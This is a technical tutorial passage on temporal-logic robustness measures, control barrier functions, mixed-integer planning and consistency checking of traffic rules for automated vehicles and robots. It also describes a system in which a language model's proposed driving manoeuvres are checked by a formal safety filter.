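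The exception also has to stay inside the "always". The formula □(ahead ⇒ (safe ∨ recent cut-in)) allows the ego to be too close only for a short time after each cut-in, while □(ahead ⇒ safe) ∨ ◇ recent cut-in allows it to tailgate for the whole drive if anyone cuts in once.

Without an exception, every cut-in that leaves too small a gap would break the rule. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) use the same exception as Maierhofer and colleagues but limit it to two seconds.

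### From truth values to margins

Robustness uses the same structure with numbers. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010), write "true" as +1 and "false" as −1. "And" is then the minimum, "or" the maximum, and "not" a change of sign. To obtain the robustness ρ, they replace the +1 or −1 of each predicate with its margin and leave everything else as it was:

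| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x(t)) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| φ ∨ ψ | max(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| □_[a,b] φ | The minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b |
| ◇_[a,b] φ | The maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same times |
| φ U_[a,b] ψ | The maximum, over the same times t′, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ, t″) from t until just before t′ |

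In the running example, the ego is 2.5 m further from the car ahead than it needs to be. Suppose it may either keep its lane or change to the left lane, where it would have 12 m more than the safe distance ahead but 4 m too little behind. The robustness of "keep the lane, or change lane with room ahead and behind" is

$$\max\big(2.5,\ \min(12,\,-4)\big)=\max(2.5,\,-4)=2.5.$$

The rule holds because keeping the lane is safe. The number alone does not show which of the two options is the safe one.

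Over the next two seconds, the car ahead slows down and the car behind on the left drops back:

| Time | Keep lane | Room ahead | Room behind | Change lane | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.5 | 12 | −4 | −4 | 2.5 |
| 1 s | 0.5 | 12 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 s | −2 | 11 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The robustness of □(keep ∨ change) is the lowest value in the last column, 0.5. The robustness of □ keep ∨ □ change is max(−2, −4) = −2, because neither option is safe the whole time.

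The same operations can express more complicated conditions. *Learning Performance-oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation* (Manda, Chen and Fazlyab, 2024) writes "at least two of three conditions" as max(min(a, b), min(b, c), min(a, c)). With margins a = 12, b = 2.5 and c = −4, this gives 2.5, the second-largest margin.

An implication p ⇒ q means ¬p ∨ q, so its robustness is max(−ρ(p), ρ(q)). This value can be high only because the condition p is far from being true, whatever the value of ρ(q). For example, the rule that a gripper within half a metre of a hand must move slowly has a robustness of 1.5 when the hand is 2 m away, even if the gripper is moving at 3 m/s.

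### What the number guarantees

The sign of the robustness decides whether the trace satisfies the formula. If the robustness is r, the formula has the same truth value on every other trace where each predicate's margin differs from the original by less than |r| at every moment. Donzé and Maler state this as a theorem, based on earlier work by Fainekos and Pappas. It holds because if every input of a minimum or maximum changes by less than some amount, so does the result. In the example, all three margins could be wrong by almost 2.5 m at once, and the ego would still have a safe option.

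A robustness of exactly zero does not show whether a formula is true or false. When the gap equals the safe distance, "gap − d_safe ≥ 0" is true and its negation is false, but both have robustness zero.

The guarantee applies to errors in the margins, which may be much larger than the measurement errors that cause them. The safe distance depends on the square of the ego's speed, so at 30 m/s an error of about 0.36 m/s in the measured speed is enough to change the margin by the full 2.5 m.

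Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, measure the distance between two signals by their largest difference at any moment, and define a signal's robustness degree by its distance from the nearest signal with the opposite truth value. They prove that the recursive calculation never overestimates this distance, but it can underestimate it considerably. Suppose the centre of a car is exactly on the line between the two 3.5 m lanes of a road. The margins for "in the left lane" and "in the right lane" are both zero, so the calculated robustness of "in the left or the right lane" is also zero, even though the centre of the car would have to move 3.5 m to leave the road.

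### Where minimum and maximum fall short

Only the worst term of an "and" affects the result. Suppose the safe-distance rule has no exception for cut-ins, and a car cuts in 28 m ahead of the ego. The margin drops to 28 − 57.5 = −29.5 m, and "always" keeps this minimum for the rest of the trace. If the margin never falls further, the robustness is the same whether the ego restores the safe distance within three seconds or never does.

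Halder and colleagues found this effect when they compared robustness measures on a car overtaking a broken-down vehicle. They drew 21 trajectories by hand for each of two moments. At the second, the car was outside its lane, and 11 trajectories that turned back towards the lane all had the same standard robustness for "always stay in the lane". Measuring only time was worse. In a simulated intersection, a planner using one such measure left the road to let an ambulance pass and never returned to its lane.

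To fix this, they include the remaining duration of a violation in each predicate's robustness and keep the ordinary minimum and maximum everywhere else. This distinguished the trajectories and increased planning time from 355 to 377 milliseconds per step. However, the new robustness value combines distance and duration, so someone has to choose how many metres to treat as equivalent to one second.

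"Eventually" has a similar weakness, because it uses only the best moment. Donzé and Maler show three signals with the same robustness, although one satisfies the condition for a long time, one only briefly, and one just before the deadline. They therefore define a separate time robustness, which measures how far events can shift without changing the truth value. If the ego vehicle has three seconds to restore its distance after a cut-in and does so in 2.2 seconds, the recovery could come up to 0.8 seconds later and still meet the deadline.

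Minimum and maximum also compare numbers in different units, which is a problem. Suppose the ego has 2.5 m to spare in distance and is 1 m/s below the speed limit. The minimum is 1, and speed determines it. In kilometres per hour, the speed margin is 3.6, so the minimum is 2.5 and distance determines it. A planner would now try to improve distance instead of speed, even though the traffic has not changed.

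Dividing each margin by a typical value removes the units. Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, suggest a function such as tanh, which maps every margin to a number between −1 and 1 and keeps its sign. Applied directly to margins in metres, tanh turns 2.5 into 0.987 and 12 into almost exactly 1, so the difference nearly disappears. Dividing by 10 m first gives 0.24 and 0.83. The robustness still has the correct sign, but it no longer gives the tolerated error in metres, and the chosen scales determine which predicate counts as the worst.

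Minimum and maximum also cause difficulties for planners that improve a trajectory step by step along the gradient, which measures how the robustness responds to small changes. In the worked example, slightly increasing the room behind leaves the result at 2.5, so that part of the gradient is zero. The gradient therefore does not show that changing lanes would become the better option, with a margin of 3, if the car behind dropped back by 7 m. When two terms are equal, the gradient jumps from that of one term to that of the other. Molnar and Ames show that a controller built on such a function can command sudden jumps in velocity at the corner of an obstacle.

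### Averaging

Averages let every term contribute, but a plain average would make the unsafe lane change look safe, since the average of 12 and −4 is 4. The averaging measures therefore treat positive and negative margins differently. For "and", the simplest version counts satisfied terms as zero if any term is violated, so the lane change gets (0 − 4)/2 = −2. For "or", it counts violated options as zero if any option is satisfied, so the whole rule gets (2.5 + 0)/2 = 1.25.

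Averaged robustness has the correct sign, but its size no longer bounds the tolerated disturbance. Halder and colleagues give the example of two conditions with margins of −100 and 0.1. The averaged robustness is −50, half the size of the actual violation. Adding a third, satisfied condition would bring it to about −33.

Another version uses the geometric mean when all terms are positive. Its slope becomes infinite as one margin approaches zero, which is where a planner most needs a reliable gradient.

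### Smooth minimum and maximum

The most common smooth replacements use exponentials. For n margins x₁, …, xₙ and a parameter κ > 0, they are

$$\text{smin}=-\frac1\kappa\ln\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\kappa x_i},\qquad \text{smax}=\frac1\kappa\ln\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\kappa x_i}.$$

The sum in smax is at least as large as its largest term and at most n times that term. Taking logarithms and dividing by κ gives the error bound for smax, and changing all signs gives the one for smin:

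$$\min_i x_i-\frac{\ln n}{\kappa}\le \text{smin}\le \min_i x_i,\qquad \max_i x_i\le \text{smax}\le \max_i x_i+\frac{\ln n}{\kappa}.$$

The smooth minimum never overstates the safety margin of an "and", but the smooth maximum can overstate the margin of an "or". Suppose the ego has two options, both 0.2 m short of the required distance, and κ = 2. The smooth maximum is −0.2 + (ln 2)/2 ≈ +0.15, so the rule appears to hold although both options break it.

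Subtracting (ln n)/κ from the smooth maximum makes it safe. Molnar and Ames describe this correction, and *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) applies it to each "or" of two terms. However, the correction can reject safe plans. With κ = 1, it lowers the robustness of 2.5 in the worked example to about 1.81, and it would lower a true margin of 0.5 m beside the same unsafe lane change to about −0.18.

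A larger κ reduces the error but brings back the abrupt changes in the gradient. *STLCG++* (2025), which describes software for computing such gradients, notes that deep learning practitioners commonly increase this parameter gradually during optimisation. The number of terms matters less, because the error grows only with its logarithm. "Always" over three seconds at ten states per second covers 31 states, so with κ = 10 the error is at most (ln 31)/10 ≈ 0.34 m.

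In nested formulas, the errors add up from level to level. The corrected version remains safe because minimum and maximum never decrease when one of their inputs increases. Manda and colleagues can therefore replace each minimum and maximum with a safe lower estimate and obtain a safe lower estimate of the whole formula.

This argument fails when a compound formula is negated, because changing the sign turns an underestimate into an overestimate. An example is the rule "if a car is ahead and has not just cut in, the distance is safe". A smooth minimum underestimates the trigger, but the implication negates the trigger, which produces an overestimate. Moving the negation to the individual predicates first avoids this problem and gives "no car ahead, or a recent cut-in, or a safe distance". This is a single "or" with three terms, and one subtracts (ln 3)/κ from its value.

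Smoothing also breaks some laws of logic. "p or p" should mean the same as p, but the uncorrected smooth maximum of x and x is x + (ln 2)/κ, so listing an option twice raises its score. The distributive laws between minimum and maximum fail too. *ScanSTL* (2026), which presents a parallel method for computing robustness, relies on these laws to evaluate "until" piece by piece, so it offers the smooth "until" only as a separate reference version.

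An alternative to smax is a weighted average whose weights grow exponentially with the values. An average never exceeds the maximum, so it needs no correction, but improving a poor option can lower the average. For margins of 2.5 and −4, with a weight of eˣ for each margin x, the result is 2.49. If the second margin improves to −1, the result falls to 2.40.

### A comparison from 2026

How much these differences matter depends on the formula. In *SparseMax-∂STL*, Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) tested five measures on a simulated wheeled robot that must stay out of a red zone until it is in a green one. One trajectory enters the red zone by 0.015 m and then waits just outside it. Another passes 0.3 m from the red zone and satisfies the whole specification. The researchers also ran an optimiser from the first trajectory to minimise control effort while requiring a smoothed robustness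 of at least zero for every part of the specification.

| Measure | Robustness, first trajectory | Robustness, second trajectory | Exact robustness after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum and maximum | −0.015 | 0.300 | not run |
| Smooth, uncorrected | +0.024 | 0.357 | −0.058 |
| Smooth, corrected | −0.076 | 0.258 | 0.045 |
| Averaging, orders 0 and 1 | −0.0001 | 1.69 | below 0.001 |
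| Averaging, orders −10 and 10 | −0.009 | 0.49 | below 0.001 |
| Sparsemax | −0.110 | 0.214 | 0.087 |

The uncorrected version accepts the first trajectory because "until" takes the maximum over the 21 moments at which the robot may enter the green zone. The violation happened before the first of these moments, so all 21 values are equal, which gives the smooth maximum its largest possible error. After the optimisation, the robot cut almost four times as far into the red zone as before.

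Both averaging measures gave the correct sign, but one gave 1.69 for a trajectory only 0.3 m from the zone. (The orders are exponents, and −10 and 10 keep the average closer to the minimum and maximum respectively.) Optimisation with these measures ended at the edge of the red zone because they preserve the sign but not the margin.

Damera and colleagues propose sparsemax, which sets a threshold near the largest or smallest value, depending on the operator. Terms beyond that threshold have no influence on the gradient. The method's error bound does not grow with the number of terms. Sparsemax helps when a short violation comes before a long wait. As the wait grew from 3 to 130 seconds, the share of the gradient from moments inside the red zone fell from 0.68 to 0.19 with the corrected smooth version, but stayed at 1 with sparsemax.

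In a second test, a simulated robot arm had to stay out of a zone reserved for a person's reach until it had picked up a part. Over 40 seconds, the corrected smooth version typically needed 17 to 20 optimisation steps to find a trajectory that satisfied the specification, while sparsemax needed one or two. Averaging with orders −10 and 10 also needed one or two, but again left almost no margin. The advantage in steps applies to optimisers that use only the gradient. Optimisers that also use second derivatives benefit because the many zeros save computation. In a follow-up with two arms sharing a hand-over zone, Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation*, found solutions up to 27 times faster than with the corrected smooth version.

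Sparsemax is also the most cautious of the measures in the table, so it rejects more safe trajectories. In 3 of 32 optimisations over 40 seconds, the arm never satisfied the sparsemax constraint. A moment beyond the threshold has no effect on the gradient, even if it is about to become critical, so the optimiser cannot account for it in advance.

*Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) keeps the exact robustness by adding variables and constraints to the optimisation problem instead of approximating the minimum and maximum. This avoids smoothing error but makes the problem larger.

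## Enforcing combined constraints in a controller

Robustness scores a whole trajectory, but a controller has to choose its next input, such as an acceleration, many times per second. A control barrier function turns a condition on the state into a limit on that input. Let x be the state and u the input, and let h(x) be non-negative exactly on the safe set. The controller may use only inputs for which

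$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the safe set h may fall quickly, but at the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all. The function h is a control barrier function if every safe state has an available input that satisfies this condition.

For the safe-distance rule, h is the gap minus the safe distance. With the running example's reaction time of one second and braking at 5 m/s², its rate of change is

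$$\dot h=(v_o-v_e)-\Big(1+\frac{v_e}{5}\Big)a+\frac{v_o}{5}\,a_o,$$

where a and a_o are the accelerations of the ego and the car ahead. At 30 and 25 m/s, with the car ahead at constant speed, this is −5 − 7a. The margin is 2.5 m, so with α(h) = h the ego must brake at 0.36 m/s² or more. If the car ahead brakes at 5 m/s², the limit becomes 3.93 m/s². The ego's brakes can always meet the demand, because even at h = 0 it is at most 5v_e/(5 + v_e), which is below 5 m/s² at every speed.

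A small optimisation problem, known as a safety filter, then finds the permitted input closest to the planned one:

$$\min_u \|u-u_{\text{planned}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha(h(x)).$$

If the planner commands an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² behind the steady car, the filter brakes at 0.36 m/s² instead. If the planner commands braking at 1 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged.

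The same condition brings the ego vehicle back after a violation. When a car cuts in 28 m ahead at 25 m/s, h is −29.5 m and the filter requires braking at 4.9 m/s². But this only makes the deficit decay exponentially, so 1.5 m may remain after three seconds. To meet a three-second deadline, h has to depend on time. If the margin is required to stay above a line that rises from −29.5 m to zero in three seconds, the initial braking required is only 2.1 m/s².

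### Corners

For a conjunction, the optimisation can include one constraint per condition or use the single function min hᵢ. A disjunction needs the single function max hᵢ, because separate constraints would all have to hold.

Neither function has a single rate of change at its corners, where two terms are equal. For example, a robot that must stay left of, right of, above or below a rectangular obstacle reaches such a corner when its margins for "left" and "above" are equal. The theory of non-smooth barrier functions, which Glotfelter, Cortés and Egerstedt introduced in 2017, handles these points by considering the rates of change of all the tied terms. A controller that enforces the condition for every tied term is safe, but for an "or" this is stricter than necessary.

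The problem does not arise when time advances in discrete steps. *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues, 2019) compares h in the next state with h in the present one, so it needs no derivative and can use minimum and maximum directly. Its algorithm tries every joint action of a robot team and chooses the best one that passes this test. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots, and the test does not cover what happens between steps.

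### One smooth function for nested conditions

Molnar and Ames build a single smooth function for any nesting of "and" and "or". They first replace each margin hᵢ by Hᵢ = exp(κhᵢ), which is always positive. An "or" adds these numbers, and an "and" combines them like electrical resistors in parallel:

$$H_{\text{or}}=H_1+H_2,\qquad H_{\text{and}}=\frac{1}{1/H_1+1/H_2}.$$

At the end, one logarithm turns the result back into a margin:

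$$h=\frac1\kappa\ln H-\frac b\kappa.$$

The buffer b compensates for the overestimate that each "or" introduces. The rate of change of an "or" is a weighted average of its options' rates, with nearly all the weight on the best option when it is clearly better than the rest. As two options become close in value, the weight shifts gradually, so the rate does not jump.

For the rectangular obstacle, the general error bound gives b = ln 4. Molnar and Ames use ln 2 because only two sides meet at each corner, and the approximation then follows the corners closely. In their second simulation, a robot passes three obstacles. Each obstacle has four conditions joined by "or", and the three groups are joined by "and". A third simulation uses "and" within each group and "or" between groups, so the robot must be between both boundaries of at least one of four roads. A robot that starts outside the road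 returns to it.

These simulations do not show that the construction works for every system. The combined h has the right sign structure, up to the approximation error, but it may still fail to be a control barrier function, because there may be a safe state in which no input satisfies the barrier condition.

*Safe Collective Control under Noisy Inputs and Competing Constraints* (Enwerem, 2023) smooths the minimum with a polynomial instead. For two margins, min(h₁, h₂) = ½(h₁ + h₂ − |h₁ − h₂|), and the polynomial replaces the absolute value's abrupt change of sign only near the corner. The printed formula for more than two margins is wrong. For margins of 5, 0 and 5, it gives 5, although the minimum is 0. Applying the two-margin formula repeatedly would avoid the error.

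### At least r of p conditions

Some requirements are awkward to write with "and" and "or", such as "at least two of these three drones must stay over the site". Ong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions*, sort the p margins and take the r-th largest, h, as a pivot. The requirement holds exactly when h ≥ 0. Every condition k then gets its own constraint:

$$\dot h_k\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h+|h_k-h|\big).$$

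The bracket equals h_k for a margin at or above the pivot, which gives the ordinary barrier condition. For a margin below the pivot, the bracket is larger than h_k, so the margin may keep falling even when it is negative. Suppose the drones' margins are 5, 2 and −3, and α(h) = h. The pivot is 2, and the margins may fall at rates of up to 5, 2 and 7. The third drone, which is outside the site, can fly further away. If it returns and its margin overtakes the second drone's, it becomes the pivot, and the second drone may leave. Tied margins have identical constraints, so the limits do not jump when drones exchange roles.

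This method expresses "and" when r = p and "or" when r = 1. It needs no smoothing, so the safe set is exact. In a simulation by Ong and colleagues, 11 agents patrol two L-shaped regions, and each region must always contain at least four agents. An L-shape takes six conditions, so there are 11 × 2 × 6 = 132 constraints. By the researchers' count, listing the permitted combinations would have produced 5,448 constraints.

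The method can restrict harmless movements. For example, suppose a robot on a line must be left of −1 or right of 1, and is now at −1. Its margin for "left" is 0 and its margin for "right" is −2, so the "right" margin may fall by at most 2 per second. The robot therefore cannot back away from the obstacle faster than 2 units per second. The method also does not guarantee that some input satisfies all p constraints. Ong and colleagues leave a full analysis of this to future work, and note that it is less of a problem when each agent has its own input.

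### Enforcing one option at a time

*Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (Jiang and Clark, 2026) handles "or" by enforcing only one option at a time. Its simpler strategy switches options when the current option's margin has fallen to a low threshold and the new option's margin is above a higher one. The gap between the thresholds prevents the controller from switching back and forth infinitely often.

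The test used a point robot and a square obstacle. From one starting position, both the smooth combination and a non-smooth method stopped the robot short of its goal. The smooth function created an unintended resting point, and the non-smooth method enforced too many constraints at once. Changing α only moved the place where the robot stopped. With switching, the robot reached the goal.

The simpler strategy requires every option to be a valid barrier function by itself. A more permissive strategy switches to another option when the current one leaves too few inputs, and requires only that some option work in each state. With N options, verifying this strategy means examining up to 2ᴺ − 1 regions where different options overlap. In a test with three overlapping discs, verification took 463 seconds, compared with 1.14 seconds for the simpler strategy.

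### Planning with binary variables

A controller that considers only the present moment may choose an option that soon runs out. Mixed-integer planning instead chooses the whole trajectory and the option for each moment together. For "keep the lane or change lanes", it introduces two variables z₁ and z₂ that can only be 0 or 1, and a number M larger than any possible violation:

$$h_{\text{keep}}\ge -M(1-z_1),\qquad h_{\text{change}}\ge -M(1-z_2),\qquad z_1+z_2\ge 1.$$

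If z₁ = 1, the trajectory must satisfy "keep the lane". If z₁ = 0, the first inequality is so loose that it has no effect. The last inequality requires at least one option to hold. A planner using these constraints could keep the lane for a second and then change lanes as soon as the car behind on the left has dropped back.

Computing time depends on the number of combinations. "Always keep the lane or change lanes" over three seconds at ten states per second involves 31 binary choices, which give 2³¹, or over two billion, combinations. Solvers can discard many of these without trying them, but in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables. *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control* (2015) therefore restricted real-time use to small systems. Nested formulas require more computation. *A More Scalable Mixed-Integer Encoding for Metric Temporal Logic*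 (2021) describes the standard method, which gives each subformula a variable for every time step. That variable may be 1 only if the subformula is true when evaluated from that step.

In *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*, Kurtz and Lin (2022) introduced an encoding in which a conjunction needs no binary variables and a disjunction of n options needs only about log₂ n. For example, "eventually within three seconds" is a choice among 31 moments, which five binary variables can encode. The encoding shortened planning considerably for long and complex formulas, but worst-case planning time still grows exponentially with the number of binary variables that remain.

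### Two demands that cannot both be met

Suppose the gap ahead of the ego is 59.5 m, so the margin is 2 m, and the car ahead brakes at 5 m/s². The barrier condition becomes −30 − 7a ≥ −2, which requires an acceleration of at most −4 m/s². A second rule protects the car behind, which follows 42 m back at the ego's speed of 30 m/s. The rule requires a gap of 30 m, so the margin is 12 m. This margin changes at a rate of 6a while the driver behind does not brake. The condition 6a ≥ −12 then requires an acceleration of at least −2 m/s².

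Braking at 4 m/s² satisfies the first constraint and coasting satisfies the second, but no acceleration satisfies both. The safety filter therefore has no solution, even though both margins are still positive. Control engineers call constraints compatible in a state if a single input satisfies them all.

Molnar and Ames give an exact test for systems without input limits. Write each rate of change as Aᵢ(x) + Bᵢ(x)u. The constraints are compatible if and only if, for all weights λᵢ ≥ 0,

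$$\sum_i\lambda_iB_i=0\quad\text{implies}\quad\sum_i\lambda_i\big(A_i+\alpha_i(h_i)\big)\ge0.$$

An input can satisfy all the constraints only if no weighted sum of them cancels the input and leaves a false statement. Here the two constraints are −4 − a ≥ 0 and a + 2 ≥ 0. Adding them cancels a and leaves −2 ≥ 0, which is false.

Replacing the two constraints with one on min(h₁, h₂) does not resolve the conflict. The minimum is 2, so the controller brakes at 4 m/s² for the car ahead and ignores the car behind, whose margin then falls by 24 m per second. If the driver behind does not react, the two margins become equal in less than half a second and the conflict returns.

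Whether the rules conflict also depends on α. With α(h) = 2h for both, one rule requires an acceleration of at most −3.71 m/s² and the other at least −4 m/s², so any value between these satisfies both. However, this α lets the margins shrink faster, so it may only delay the conflict. *Verification of High-Order Control Barrier Functions by Computing Class K Functions* (2025) presents ways to compute functions α that keep several constraints feasible together. If the ego assumes that the driver behind will brake at 2 m/s², it may brake at up to 4.33 m/s², and the rules become compatible even with the original α.

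### Checking compatibility in advance

Checking one state is easy, but a designer needs to know that no conflict will arise anywhere the system operates. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, prove this for upper and lower limits on several quantities that the inputs can control independently. If a car must drive at between 20 and 30 m/s, and α(h) = h, its acceleration must be at least 20 − v and at most 30 − v. These bounds are always 10 m/s² apart, so some acceleration always satisfies both. The proof does not apply to the gaps ahead and behind, because a single acceleration cannot control both independently. It also assumes unlimited inputs, so the permitted accelerations may exceed what the engine or brakes can deliver. *Feasibility of multiple robust control barrier functions for bounding box constraints*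 (2025) studies similar limits for systems with bounded inputs.

Where no such proof exists, one can test sample states, but the states between them may still fail. Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2026), in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls*, give an example with one state variable x and an input u between 0 and 10:

| State | First constraint | Second constraint | Compatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | u ≤ 0.625 | u ≥ 0 | yes |
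| x = 1.5 | u ≤ 1.36 | u ≥ 1.5 | no |
| x = 3 | u ≤ 7 | u ≥ 3 | yes |

They then prove conditions under which success at a region's corner points does extend to its interior. These conditions require the constraints to curve in suitable directions between the corners. One test is to search for a single input that works at every corner. For three connected rooms that must stay between 25 and 30 °C, this test showed that opening all heater valves to 78% satisfies all six constraints throughout the region.

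If no common input exists, blending the corner inputs may work. For example, suppose one corner permits only inputs from −1 to −0.9 and another only inputs from 0.9 to 1. Halfway between the corners, the average of their inputs is feasible. For linear systems with linear limits and suitable α, blending always works if every corner has a feasible input. Mousavi and colleagues name adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as examples. All their tests are one-sided, so a region that fails them may still be free of conflicts.

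### Filtering a language model's proposals

*SanDRA* applies a similar filter to whole manoeuvres. A program describes the traffic scene in words, and a language model returns three manoeuvres in order of preference. Each combines a speed action (keep speed, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane action (stay, move left or move right). SanDRA translates a manoeuvre into a formula, so that "accelerate" becomes "always accelerate by more than 0.2 m/s²" and "move left" becomes "eventually always be in the left lane". It can use "and" to combine this formula with three traffic rules: keep a safe distance, do not brake abruptly without reason, and obey the speed limits.

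Next, the program computes the reachable set, which contains the states that the ego vehicle can reach at each time step without hitting anything or breaking the formula. If the set becomes empty before the end of the planning period, the program rejects the manoeuvre and tries the next one. If it rejects all three, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory, which the program computes in parallel. The computed sets are slightly too large, so an empty set proves that no suitable trajectory exists, but a non-empty set does not guarantee one. A planner still has to find a trajectory, and if it cannot, the car follows the fail-safe one.

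In one test, a car approached a traffic light at 7.7 m/s, and the user had asked it to drive faster. The model, GPT-4o, first proposed accelerating into the right lane, but the reachable set became empty after 2.4 seconds. Moving right at constant speed also failed. Decelerating in the current lane passed the collision check but failed once the program added the traffic rules. The car was too fast to restore its safe distance without braking abruptly, so it could not satisfy both the safe-distance and braking rules, and the fail-safe trajectory brought it to a standstill. Under the formal braking rule, fail-safe braking is justified, so this stop did not violate the rule.

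The researchers compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier driving agent based on a language model, in a motorway simulator. They also compared two ways of predicting other cars: by their most likely trajectories, or by sets containing every behaviour that traffic rules and physical limits allow. The results for dense traffic on four lanes were:

| Method | Runs without collision | Steps without collision or rule violation (of 30) | Distance in completed runs | Steps in fail-safe mode |
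|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 8.0 | 94.8 m | none available |
| Likely trajectories, no rules | 73.3% | 10.9 | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| Likely trajectories, with rules | 96.7% | 19.9 | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| All behaviours, no rules | 100% | 14.1 | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| All behaviours, with rules | 100% | 20.9 | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

The controller eliminated collisions in all three traffic settings by considering all permitted behaviours. Adding the rules improved compliance but made the car brake in fail-safe mode about a quarter of the time, partly because the simulator usually starts it too close to the car ahead. Even the best version broke at least one rule in about nine of 30 steps.

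Safety verification took 0.033 seconds on average, whereas GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 167 m. A smaller model running locally answered in 0.67 seconds. There are only 12 combinations of actions, and checking them without a language model took less time than waiting for one to answer, so the filter can find a safe manoeuvre without the model. The model ranks the manoeuvres, taking into account what the passenger has asked for.

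## What it means for a rule set to be consistent

A controller can reach a state in which no acceleration satisfies two barrier conditions at once. Rules can also conflict before anyone has built a controller. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, the requirements for a vehicle must be free of contradictions. "Free of contradictions" has at least four precise meanings. Each example in this table passes the test in its own row and fails the test in the next.

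| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Some trace satisfies all the rules. | "If a car is ahead, brake" and "If a car is ahead, do not brake" |
| Some trace satisfies them, and every trigger occurs in it. | "Accelerate when below the speed limit" and "Do not accelerate while being overtaken" |
| Whenever triggers can occur together, some trace with those triggers satisfies the rules. | "Keep a safe distance" and "Never drive below 20 m/s on the motorway" |
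| The ego has a strategy that satisfies the rules whatever the others do within stated assumptions. | The same two rules, assuming that nobody ahead drives below 20 m/s and nobody cuts in |

### Triggers that never meet

The two braking rules are jointly satisfiable because an ego vehicle alone on the road satisfies both vacuously. No trace that contains a car ahead can satisfy both.

The second pair of rules comes from Becker (2025), in *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts*. (A Traffic Sequence Chart is a formal diagram that states a traffic requirement as a sequence of pictured situations.) Both triggers occur in the following trace, and the ego keeps both rules throughout:

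1. Another car is behind the ego in the same lane, and the ego is below the speed limit.
2. The other car stays behind while the ego accelerates to the limit.
3. The other car overtakes, and the ego holds its speed.

Yet the rules conflict whenever another car overtakes the ego vehicle while it is below the speed limit. The trace avoids this conflict because the two triggers never occur together. Becker points out that a solver can find such a trace by joining separate traces for the individual rules end to end. In the third phase, the other car even has to break the speed limit, which the solver allows because the rules bind only the ego vehicle.

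Becker's stricter test, strong existential consistency, takes into account when the rules are triggered. It covers every selection of the rules and every choice of start and end times for their triggers. If some trace has the triggers at those times, at least one such trace must also satisfy the rules. Without the "if" condition, a rule for snow and a rule for dry roads would wrongly count as contradictory, because their triggers can never occur together. Becker infers from results about related logics that no program can perform this test in general, and so replaces it with a weaker one called partial consistency.

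Rules can pass even the stricter test when the ego can obey them only if the other agents cooperate. The safe-distance and minimum-speed rules pass because the car ahead might drive at a steady 25 m/s. If that car instead brakes to a standstill, the ego has to break one of the two rules. Under the assumptions in the last row of the table, an ego that starts 20 m behind the other car can obey both rules by holding 20 m/s, because the gap never shrinks and the safe distance at that speed is never more than 20 m in the running example.

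### From a formula to an automaton

A program can decide whether any trace satisfies an LTL formula. It translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite graph that reads an infinite trace one state at a time. The automaton accepts a trace if the trace can follow a path that visits an accepting node infinitely often. Such a path exists exactly when the graph has a route from the start to an accepting node and from there back to the same node, so the program only has to search the graph.

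Becker's pair shows how this works. Let b mean that the ego is below the limit, o that another car is overtaking it, and a that it is accelerating:

$$\square(b\Rightarrow a)\;\wedge\;\square(o\Rightarrow\neg a).$$

Three labels have eight combinations of truth values. One rule excludes the two in which b is true and a is false, and the other excludes the two in which o and a are both true. Four remain:

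| Situation | b | o | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | false | false | false |
| Accelerating at or above the limit | false | false | true |
| Accelerating below the limit | true | false | true |
| Being overtaken at or above the limit | false | true | false |

We add ◇b ∧ ◇o to require that both triggers occur. The automaton now needs four nodes to record which triggers have occurred so far, and the node for "both" is accepting. The program finds a path in which the vehicle accelerates below the limit, is overtaken at the limit, and then cruises forever.

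We instead add ◇(b ∧ o), which requires the triggers to overlap. This automaton has two nodes, "not yet" and "done", and only a state in which b and o are both true leads from the first to the second. None of the four combinations makes both true, so no path reaches "done", the accepting node, which proves that the rules conflict.

The number of nodes can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, but the program needs relatively little memory because it can generate nodes as it needs them and then discard them.

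The automaton treats labels as independent unless the formula relates them. Suppose "far" means a gap of at least 57.5 m and "near" a gap of at most 40 m. No car can satisfy □far ∧ ◇near, but the automaton accepts a trace in which both labels are true at once. The rule writer has to add □¬(far ∧ near) to exclude that trace.

Labels can also produce a false contradiction when a single label stands for two different thresholds. SanDRA defines accelerating as exceeding 0.2 m/s², while Esterle and colleagues' rule for a car being overtaken forbids only acceleration above 0.5 m/s². Under these two definitions, an ego vehicle that accelerates at 0.3 m/s² satisfies both of Becker's rules.

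### A game against the other agents

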